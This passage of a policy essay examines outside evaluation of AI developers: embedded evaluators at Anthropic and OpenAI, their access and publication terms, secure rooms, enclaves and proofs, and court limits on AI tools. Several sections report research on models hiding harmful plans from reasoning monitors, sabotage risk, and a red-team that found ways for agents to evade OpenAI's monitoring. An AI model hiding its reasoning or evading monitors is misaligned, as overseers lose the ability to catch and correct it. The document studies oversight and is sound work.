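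Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside assessments had proved limited in finance and aviation. She wants such assessments accompanied by measurement standards, a duty to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would rather have a federal agency like the FAA that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). The FAA could have withheld approval from the 737 MAX, but it did not understand MCAS well enough to see a reason to do so.

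## Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer, with access close to that of its staff, so that they can learn of changes as they happen. The FAA learned about MCAS in fragments because Boeing did not keep its documents up to date. An outsider working beside the engineers might have heard about the changes sooner.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable for decisions that rest partly on evidence it cannot publish, so it shows the evidence to outside evaluators who publish their conclusions. It hopes these evaluators will come to understand its systems as well as its own staff do.

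Until recently, outside testers often received a model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and nobody can learn this by questioning the finished model.

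Employees can also tell a reviewer what to ask for. In the invented case, one of the developer's biologists might mention over lunch that the version without refusal training did much better on the troubleshooting test. The reviewer, who didn't know that version existed, would then know to request the results.

### One question that changed a risk report

METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and asked people not to call them audits. Its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report was much more thorough.

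Anthropic argued in a report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions they take on their own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work, during which METR's reviewers read the unredacted report, a critique by another Anthropic team and samples of test data. They could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

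METR sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its assessment would depend on. Several concerned the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Monitors read this reasoning to catch a model planning something harmful, but if training penalises the model for writing such plans down, it may learn to hide them. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. METR asked for details, so Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

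This is good evidence for close access, because the reviewers' question exposed a mistake in the company's own account of its training. But the reviewers also had to know enough about training to ask it. The reviewer of the 400 pages might not have thought of it even after ten weeks in the same Slack channel.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but disagreed about whether Opus 4 could hide bad intentions, because a simple kind of misbehaviour might become instinctive and need no written reasoning. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems.

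METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with the beliefs of employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR interviewed only one person before publication. That person's account broadly matched the company's. If one in five relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, interviewing one at random would have a 20 percent chance of reaching someone who knew, and interviewing ten would have an 89 percent chance. But volunteers are not a random sample, and people who know something embarrassing may be the least likely to come forward.

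### Learning the subject from the people under review

METR's staff already understood how developers train models. A reviewer who knew little biology would have to learn it from the developer's biologists, who would explain why their test was a good one. After a few months, the reviewer might agree simply because no one had offered another view. Goldman would call this person a non-discriminating reflector, whose agreement adds nothing to the developer's claim.

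Embedding therefore teaches a reviewer much more about how the company works than about a science such as biology. Only the developer's staff can explain its training process and monitoring, but many biologists work elsewhere. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

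Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risk, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. To review a file like the 400 pages, SecureBio's biologists would need at least as much access as METR's staff have.

### From company approval to independent publication

A year before OpenAI admitted embedded evaluators, it had to approve anything its outside testers published about their work for the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says this was to protect confidentiality and check facts. Contract excerpts show that testers had to keep the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract confidential. OpenAI offered to pay testers and never made payment depend on their results.

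METR negotiated more freedom for a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
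3. The company decided which non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report covering all four companies, which they had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication.

Until a company had approved some of its information for the public report, it could leave the pilot for any reason without readers learning that it had taken part. This was a serious weakness, because a company with bad results had the most reason to leave. METR also let companies remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and told readers only when it judged this highly relevant to its conclusions. METR accepts that the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability.

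AI companies could still control what some outside reviewers published. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed an August report for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, but readers still had to trust that it would have treated a harsh review the same way.

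The outside inquiry into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident was much shorter. Three researchers had six days to work on seven agreed questions. A fixed list makes it harder for a company to avoid a subject, but investigators with so little time can hardly follow up anything the list leaves out.

### The terms now in force

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar promise.

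Anthropic announced METR's team on 15 October. A short Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), summarises the terms from the company's own post. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Two of the four published their own detailed terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

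| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with no announced end date | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception |
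| Equipment and access | Company laptops, office space, and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, with tools and computing power | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, on devices OpenAI supplies |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

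METR's work at OpenAI starts with misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers or actions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and he's probably right. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but work done mainly for the developer does not give the public an independent assessment.

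Anthropic's terms are better for an evaluator who does not yet know what to look for. METR's team at Anthropic can move from one subject to another, while an assessor at OpenAI starts with a defined subject and has to ask for more. Transluce can request further access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so the public will learn of any refusal, as it would not if an evaluator left without saying anything.

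Accounts also differ on what Anthropic could redact. Anthropic gave customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. But METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds much broader. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

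The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Apollo argued for embedding evaluators on the grounds that serious risks can appear long before release. If Transluce found deception in an unreleased model, it could not tell the public, though it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that will receive the unredacted report. A short public statement that Transluce had reported a serious concern to the committee would reveal little to competitors.

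Both companies chose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. In the Microsoft case, by contrast, the government's side chose one of the three experts.

Apollo's and Transluce's pilots have fixed end dates. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to the broader assessment.

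### Which employees can an evaluator talk to?

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. OpenAI is stricter and lets Apollo talk freely only to employees it has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

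Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read its internal Slack. She thinks interviews are important because employees "tell you what you're missing". A list of approved contacts weakens this benefit, since the company may not think to approve the one person who knows about a neglected problem.

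Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee can be mistaken about another team's work. Apollo can still use a remark as a lead and look for evidence in the training records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

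OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

The November terms still fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI didn't have to run them, but he doesn't think they fulfill the promise. He hopes they will lead to something stronger.

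### Friends and free tokens

Lilian Edwards, a scholar of internet law, and Chiodo have both warned of capture, in which reviewers grow too close to the company they are reviewing. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges (2026) says in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside.

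METR also has financial ties to AI developers. It refuses cash from them, but acknowledges that they have given it access and tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using their models. Gyges values these tokens at millions of dollars. He also points out that METR recently received ten million dollars through a programme at RAND, a research institute. The money came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He suspects that everyone expected METR to get it, but admits he cannot prove this.

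The tokens are the weaker part of this objection, because testing a model thoroughly takes a lot of them. A public agency could buy them for the evaluator, which would remove the suspicion at some cost to taxpayers.

Social ties are harder to deal with. People who can judge this work often trained together or worked at the same few companies, so barring reviewers who have friends at the company would exclude many of the qualified people, as the ban on competitors did in the image-generator case. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. An evaluator could also assign each review to staff who have no close ties to the company.

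But even a reviewer with no friends at the company would need its goodwill. METR explains that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected its judgment in the early-2026 pilot. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected to relatively few redactions. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

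METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a poorly supported claim is normally good practice. But a reviewer who did not need to be invited back might have investigated the claim until it was well supported or clearly wrong. The British centre that read Huawei's code also depended on the company, but it had a board with a government chair to publish harsh findings. METR has no comparable public body supporting it.

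### Too few people, with no right to stay

Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands of staff and millions of users. He doubts METR could even record what Anthropic does.

A small team can still find a serious problem if it chooses the right one to look for. METR's October 2026 report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describes a test by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. For three weeks they had deep access to the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the system, and discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the test began. OpenAI has since said it monitors every such run for its most capable models.

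This answers only part of the objection, because the two researchers had a single system to attack. Six people covering all of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices will leave most of them unexamined at any given time. They should publish a list of what they did not examine, so that nobody takes a lack of comment as approval.

Gyges's final point is that Anthropic can remove METR, whereas a bank cannot remove its resident examiners. METR would presumably tell the public if Anthropic expelled it, and the prospect of embarrassment might be enough to deter Anthropic. That prospect would be less likely to stop Anthropic from quietly letting the arrangement lapse or replacing METR with a more agreeable evaluator.

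A contract could require the company to give public notice and reasons before it ends an evaluator's access early. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, though each developer would choose its own. Neither measure would give an evaluator a regulator's power to stop a release.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

All of these arrangements depend on employees feeling free to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

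OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

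An outsider cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, and an employee who helps an outside evaluator can still handle secrets carelessly. But colleagues who do not know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. An evaluator would find this hard to detect, because an employee who is keeping quiet looks much like one who has nothing to report.

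OpenAI's list of approved contacts may help, because people on it at least know they are allowed to talk. For everyone else, the company should state in writing which subjects and channels are permitted, and promise not to punish anyone who keeps to them. Evaluators should also choose some interviewees themselves and talk to them without a manager present. In 2025 Anthropic let METR contact employees privately to arrange one-to-one interviews, so a developer can allow this without giving up control of its secrets.

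## Giving reviewers secure rooms and tools

Protective orders, security clearances and embedding let a few trusted people see secret evidence. A technical solution would instead let many specialists test the evidence without keeping any of it. The judge in the image-generator case excluded Ben Zhao because Zhao could not have kept what he learned separate from his later research. If a sealed computer had run his tests and returned only the results, he would have learned much less confidential information.

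Such tools could also narrow the expertise gap by letting more people take part in the review. As with published work, many people looking for a subtle flaw are more likely to find it. The developer could give access to people it would never let into the building, including researchers who break safeguards for a living.

A secure room requires the most trust, followed by remote access that returns only approved results, then hardware enclaves, and finally cryptographic proofs.

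### Rooms and compartments

A secure room, or clean room, holds the evidence on computers that reviewers cannot connect to anything outside. Courts already use such rooms for source code, but reviewing a frontier model also requires enough computing power to run it. Reviewers learn more here than with any of the other tools because they can read whole documents, follow up on unexpected findings and look at the model's answers one by one. The developer still decides what goes into the room. The main costs are supervision, travel and the specialists' time, so only a few people can take part.

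The case for keeping files in the room is strong. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recounts how Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A room cannot, however, stop people from remembering what they read. This matters little for a model's weights, which nobody can memorise, but a biologist could easily memorise a laboratory step.

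Compartments limit what each person can remember. The biologist might see only the questions and answers about biology, and the security engineer only the monitoring system. The danger is that nobody sees the whole, as happened in the FAA's review of MCAS. Someone has to see enough of every compartment to notice what they leave out. In the invented review, that person would be the reviewer, who might not recognise an omission.

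### Sending in tests from outside

With remote access, a specialist writes a test, the developer's computers run it, and only an approved result comes back. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, discuss a version in which the developer must read and approve all the specialist's code before running it. Many specialists can use such a system without travelling, but the developer has to pay people to check every test and result, and can refuse a test it dislikes.

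Limiting how much information results can carry protects large secrets much better than small ones. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 1,000 bits, a tiny fraction of the trillions of bits in a large model's weights. But 1,000 bits are enough for about 125 characters of text, and a dangerous laboratory tip may be no longer than that, so someone who knows biology has to check the results before their release.

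With remote access, the specialist also cannot browse the data. Bucknall and colleagues point out that asking whether a training dataset contains a particular item may help find a copyright violation but is a poor way to search for harmful content in general. Remote access therefore works best when someone with broader access has already worked out what to ask.

### Hiding the test from the developer

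A developer that approves every test also gets to read it. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators need protection from developers as well as the reverse, and call this the problem of mutual privacy. They define it with four sets of information:

- P<sub>M</sub> is what the model's owner wants to keep private;
- R<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator needs from the owner;
- P<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator wants to keep private;
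- R<sub>M</sub> is what the owner needs from the evaluator.

A mutual privacy problem exists when P<sub>M</sub> and R<sub>E</sub> overlap and P<sub>E</sub> and R<sub>M</sub> also overlap, so that each side needs something the other wants to hide. In the invented case, the biologist wants to examine the model's internal workings, which the developer wants to protect. The developer wants to monitor the biologist's queries for attempts to steal the model, but the biologist wants to keep them secret.

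One reason to keep test questions secret is that they may end up in the model's training data, even by accident, after which a high score means little. A developer that knows how an evaluator measures success can also improve the result without making the model safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that recognised the official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and let the emission controls underperform at other times. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model. A test of dangerous abilities may also contain dangerous information.

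Evaluators already hold back their best questions for this reason. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, gave OpenAI's o3 model only a "semi-private" set of questions, because every question had to pass through a commercial system. Some developers promise not to keep certain customers' queries, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. Keeping questions secret matters even more when few people can write a good test, because specialists are more willing to lend a test if they can use it again.

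However, secrecy can make a review less effective. METR, then part of a group called ARC, audited an early model, and Anthropic staff said afterwards that they could have helped find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about METR's methods. Bucknall and colleagues answer that the developer can give evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators have to rediscover things its staff already know. METR might manage this, but the reviewer of the 400 pages might not. A better compromise would be for the developer's staff to help with practice questions but never see the final ones.

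### Running a sealed test on a sealed model

A hardware enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a program on data the machine's owner cannot read. Before anyone sends the enclave a secret, the processor issues a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the program inside. An enclave can therefore run one party's test on another party's model without showing either party the other's secret.

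This would help with a weakness in the biologist's earlier result, which rested on only 20 critical questions. The model's score of 13, or 65 percent, has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so its lead of 10 points over the specialists could easily be luck. Suppose a public health agency asks a dozen specialists to write 200 new questions about the same steps. The test could then run as follows:

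1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes their cryptographic fingerprint. The agency does the same with its questions and answers.
2. Engineers for both sides read the program that will question the model, grade its answers and report only the totals.
3. Each side checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave holds this program, then sends it a decryption key.
4. The enclave runs the test, reports the totals and erases everything else.

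If the model gets 132 questions right, it scores 66 percent, with a margin of error of about 7 points. If specialists who take the same test average 55 percent, the model's lead is unlikely to be luck. The reviewer can understand this result without knowing any biology, and the developer has not seen the questions.

But if the model scores only 22 percent, it may know little about the subject, or it may have refused to answer most of the questions. In a secure room, a biologist would notice the refusals at once, but nobody reads the answers inside the enclave. The program should therefore count refusals separately, and the agency should also test the version of the model without refusal training. Someone has to plan both precautions before the test begins.

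The developer also chooses which model to seal. The reviewer can compare the sealed model's fingerprint with the released model's, but the developer never releases the version without refusal training, so it could substitute a weaker model for that version. To make this harder, the program could also give both versions some difficult but harmless questions, on which they should score about the same.

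Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the reviewer's team also needs an engineer who can tell whether the program does what it should. Real enclaves have done less than the hypothetical one. Bucknall and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration in which the enclave could run only a standard benchmark, and the evaluator learned the model's architecture, though not its weights. Neither they nor Hurel and colleagues estimate the cost of any of these tools.

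### Proving which model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its weights and then attach a proof to each answer, showing that the model with that fingerprint produced it. The reviewer would not need to see the weights or trust a chip manufacturer.

Such proofs would make it harder for a developer to submit one model for testing and sell another. For now, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers give each model version an arbitrary identifying number, which would contain no information about how the model works. Using a number avoids the computing needed for a proof, which is far more than the answer takes, but the reviewer has to trust the developer to use the number honestly.

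Proofs also leave the developer with much of the control. Bucknall and colleagues found that all the published designs for auditing with zero-knowledge proofs let the developer see the whole audit, so they do not keep the evaluator's questions confidential. A proof would do almost nothing to make up for the reviewer's lack of biology expertise, since it could certify the answers to a badly designed test as easily as to a good one.

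### Rating the risks of access

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI developers and evaluators, and published it in May 2026. They count six types of access in their summary and seven in the body, and match them with seven categories of risk:

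- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer built it;
- tampering with the model;
- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen login credentials;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

A high rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. These are some of the ratings, with a dash where none applies:

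| Type of access | Theft | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading its internal workings | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing its internal workings | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect them to change. They consider permission to change a model the riskiest type of access overall. Querying a model and seeing test results are among the least risky, though leaked results can still do harm.

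The ratings cover only the risks of granting access. Every type of access carries some risk, so a developer that relied on the ratings alone could always find a reason to refuse. Hurel and colleagues say elsewhere that the deepest access probably allows the most accurate assessments, and a developer should weigh that benefit against the risk each time.

Hurel and colleagues suggest controls that include enclaves, rooms from which nobody can export files, background checks, and credentials that expire automatically. Two of their other controls could make a review worse. If the developer logs and examines every session, it may learn the evaluator's secret questions. They also want evaluators to request only the access they need, but a reviewer with little expertise may not know what that is. The developer could help by providing a complete index of its model versions and test runs, so that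 the reviewer at least knows what exists.

### Reviewers can leak too

Developers have reason to worry about how reviewers handle their secrets. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. When a developer gives it an unreleased model, METR assigns a codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can see its answers. Staff use the codename even with colleagues who know which model it is.

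Many of the slips METR warns its staff about have little to do with hacking. A calendar entry may appear on the screen outside a meeting room. Someone who truthfully says that METR lacks access to one model may help a listener guess which model it can access. Staff might also reveal information by betting on a public prediction market. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

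These precautions are sensible, but they reduce the number of people who can catch a mistake. A METR researcher who knew a lot about laboratory work could not spot a problem in a colleague's evaluation without permission to see it. METR shares its methods and tasks more widely among its staff, so colleagues can at least criticise the design of a test.

METR (2026) also disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026 a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app turned off its login check without warning. An attacker asked an agent for the key that METR used to access public models, got it, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal work also uses huge amounts of computing. The developer had provided the credits free, so METR received no bill that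 would have shown the extra use.

In May attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving them access. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to search unpublished test data, and the database contained some sensitive material that should not have been there. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or obtained any private data.

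METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information to the attackers and calls both near misses. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and increased its monitoring. The researcher in the March incident had no access to sensitive data, so METR's internal barriers probably limited the damage. But the May incident shows how a file in the wrong database can defeat such barriers. If the database had been kept in a developer's secure room, an attacker on the internet could not have searched it.

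### Can the reviewer ask an AI for help?

A reviewer who knows little biology might want to give the 400 pages to a chatbot and ask what is missing. The reviewer may not be allowed to do this, whether or not the answer would improve their judgment. US courts have begun to restrict the use of AI tools on confidential material in lawsuits, and a developer could easily copy those restrictions into a contract for a confidential review.

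The strictest and simplest of these rules comes from *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council*, in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota barred the parties in July 2025 from uploading confidential data to "any generative artificial intelligence platform". Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, objects that this treats a secure business tool like a public chatbot, but accepts that such a clear rule is almost impossible to break by accident.

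In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, the Colorado judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) set conditions on using AI tools with confidential material instead of banning them. The provider's contract had to prevent it from training on the material or sharing it unnecessarily, and had to let the user have the material deleted. The plaintiff, who was suing his former employer without a lawyer, had to reveal which tool he had used on confidential documents. The judge admitted that her conditions ruled out most free and cheap tools, which put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. A small nonprofit that reviews AI models could be at the same disadvantage.

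*Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas), also from March 2026, covers more documents. Residents near a chemical plant were suing its owners over pollution. The judge barred both sides from putting even non-confidential documents from the case into open AI tools, which learn from what users give them, but allowed closed tools that met security conditions. She thought it was practically impossible to retrieve data from an open tool. She was more worried about mass uploads than about single pages, where the rule looks odd because the parties could still post a non-confidential document on a website. She also expected companies to hand over more documents if they did not have to fear such uploads, and an AI developer might respond the same way.

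In May 2026 Judge Peter Kang declined to add an AI clause to the Northern District of California's model protective order in *Litton v. Roblox*. According to eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court*, he thought his own standing order already covered the subject. That order requires anyone who uses an AI tool to obey the protective order and keep records that prove it, such as every prompt. In a piece published by EDRM (2026), a lawyer objected that the standing order seems to concern court filings more than the private analysis of evidence. The ordinary limits on disclosure still applied, so the decision did not permit anyone to upload secrets.

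Keeping confidential files on one's own computer may not be enough if an AI agent can open them. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports a 2 December ruling against Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb is suing over a trademark. Tillman had let an AI agent connected to his ChatGPT account open a folder of Airbnb's confidential files, without first certifying the safeguards that the protective order required. He argued that he had never uploaded the files, but the judge held that giving the agent access counted as submitting them.

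The safest way to get AI help with the secret file is to run a model with downloadable weights on an offline computer in the secure room. In reviews of AI developers, this also avoids using a commercial tool whose provider may be the developer under review or one of its competitors. The reviewer should still get written permission, since a clause as broad as the one in *Fiorito* might cover offline models too.

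Outside the room, the reviewer can use any AI tool to study public material, a use Dominguez Braswell expressly left open. The reviewer could ask what a complete set of biological tests normally includes, then look for those tests in the file. But asking about a particular laboratory step from the file could reveal the secret.

The reviewer should keep a record of every prompt they use on the file. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling that an expert's opinions were based partly on the prompts her team used to choose her documents. Her team had not kept a complete record of those prompts. If the reviewer of the 400 pages asks an AI to pick out the 40 most important, someone else needs to see exactly what the AI was told to look for. That person should be independent of the developer, which could otherwise learn from the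 prompts what the reviewer plans to test.

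## Publishing the evidence instead of relying on a sealed review

Outsiders cannot check the verdict of a sealed review, however well a court, a government or a company chooses the reviewers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She worked on METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, so she has first-hand experience of a confidential review.

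Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about auditing because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish test scores, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. The companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. She would therefore have outside investigators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence and publishing what they find.

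If the evidence were published, readers would still have to trust the investigators to report honestly what they saw, but they would no longer have to trust the investigators' judgment on hard scientific questions. A sealed review requires both kinds of trust, and the second is the problem when reviewers may lack the expertise to evaluate the evidence. The reviewer of the 400 pages, for example, is honest but could still misread every test in the file.

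Publication also lets people judge the evaluators. Cotra argues that if an evaluator investigates a company and reports only a general verdict, it is very hard to tell whether the investigation was any good. Published evidence would help readers distinguish a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. It would also give Goldman's novice open debate among experts and, eventually, a track record, both of which a sealed file usually lacks.

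She expects publishing the evidence to have two other benefits. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to exchange detailed safety information in private, so they learn mainly from each other's publications, which rarely contain enough detail to copy. Scientists outside the industry would probably accept less risk in exchange for speed, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than company employees do from moving fast.

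Cotra doesn't expect perfect openness. The Hugging Face report included an appendix on methods but not the investigators' prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret its findings about as well as she can.

### Attackers and rivals

Anthropic says it withholds some safety information because it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive.

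The first reason is enough to keep parts of the 400 pages confidential, because nobody should publish the laboratory steps that the model can help with. But the developer could replace those steps with letters and publish the number of attempts per question, the scoring rules and how it recruited the human specialists. An outside tester could find many of the file's weaknesses from that information alone.

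The second reason for withholding evidence concerns safety as well as profit. Anthropic removed evidence from a METR report on how fast the company's research was speeding up. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, told a British parliamentary committee that the company did so because the evidence could accelerate other AI developers. Dario Amodei had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". If fast progress is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it makes everyone less safe. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar argument but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

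This argument is much stronger for withholding methods than for withholding results. A rival learns little from hearing that Anthropic's progress has doubled, but might learn a lot from hearing which change in training caused it. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied in a letter that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety (Byrne, 2026). Anthropic may sincerely want to avoid speeding up its rivals, but it also profits from keeping the same facts secret, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

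Wider disclosure could also discourage developers from looking for problems in their models. METR acknowledged this risk in an earlier proposal on what companies should share, according to a summary by PulseAugur, a news aggregator. Requiring developers to run specific tests and publish the results would make it harder for them to avoid finding problems.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is a good case for judging this dispute because the reviewers were skilled, they had deep access, and most of their best evidence stayed secret. They were trying to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research.

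METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations. The data included scores for unreleased models, though METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try them.

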